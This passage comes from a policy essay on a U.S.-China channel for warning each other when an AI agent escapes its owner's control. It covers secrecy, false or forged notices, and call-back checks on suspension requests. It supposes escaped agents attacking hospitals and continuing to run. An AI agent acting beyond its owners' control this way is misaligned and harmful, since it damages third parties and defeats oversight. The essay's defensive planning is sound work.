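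Finding the right staff may be harder than agreeing on the principle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the technical ability to test models and national security authority. China has done more planning at home. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI in September 2025. Karson and Koh note that China's national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

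IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes supporting the notification procedure with shared definitions, routine exchanges and a joint review after each incident. The review deserves more attention than it gets, because governments could learn why a warning had taken six hours and send the next one faster. Each would also learn whether the other had told the truth.

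A wider agreement looks unlikely soon. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But in the summer, Australia and Hugging Face needed a call from a company in California, which American law could require without a global treaty.

### Secrecy, false alarms and bad faith

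Governments will hesitate to tell a rival that they have lost control of an AI agent, because the notice would show which of their companies has weak security and roughly what its agents can do. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have recommended talks with China on the grounds that the talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have access to the same argument, which gives them a strong reason to disclose as little as possible.

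A first notice can leave out most of what the sender would want to hide. B's hospital needs to know which accounts the agent used, which addresses it came from and whether it is still running, but not the model's name, its training or the reason for the test. Karson and Koh likewise propose limiting their channel to technical facts and excluding attribution and intelligence.

False alarms are a smaller problem for notices than for responses. A mistaken notice takes B's response team a few hours to handle, and the calculation above shows that a company can tolerate many mistaken suspensions. The main damage comes later, when people stop reading warnings because so many have been false. Each country should therefore publish how many notices it sent each year and how many concerned real incidents.

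A hostile state could also send a false notice to pass off its own attack as an escaped agent's. The victim should judge the notice by what happens next. A government that had really lost control of an agent would want it stopped, and could name the account, suspend it and preserve the logs. If the attack continued after the promised suspension, the victim should give the notice little weight. Sending a notice also shouldn't excuse the sender from paying for the damage, or states could use false notices to avoid liability for their attacks.

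Karson and Koh worry that China may demand concessions in exchange for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal risk. This is partly outside anyone's control, but Washington can avoid making it worse by not treating the channel as a favour from China. An American notice that reached Beijing in ten minutes could also prevent a Chinese overreaction even if Beijing never sent one back.

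Jiang warns that automatic responses could turn an accident into a conflict. But every step marked for advance approval in the table above takes effect either on the owner's own systems or at the company responsible for the agent, so B never accesses A's computers. A response team that wanted to disable a server in A would have to ask A or wait for its own ministers to decide.

Attackers could also exploit suspension requests. Suppose the hospitals in B use defensive agents that run on a model from A. An attacker who could forge a request from B's response team might have those agents suspended just before breaking in. The company in A should call back on a number it already has, such as the one in the UN directory, and ask for evidence linking a particular account to the intrusion. The call-back would take a few minutes. In the timed example, five more minutes would mean about six more affected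 systems, but confirming who made the request is worth that delay.
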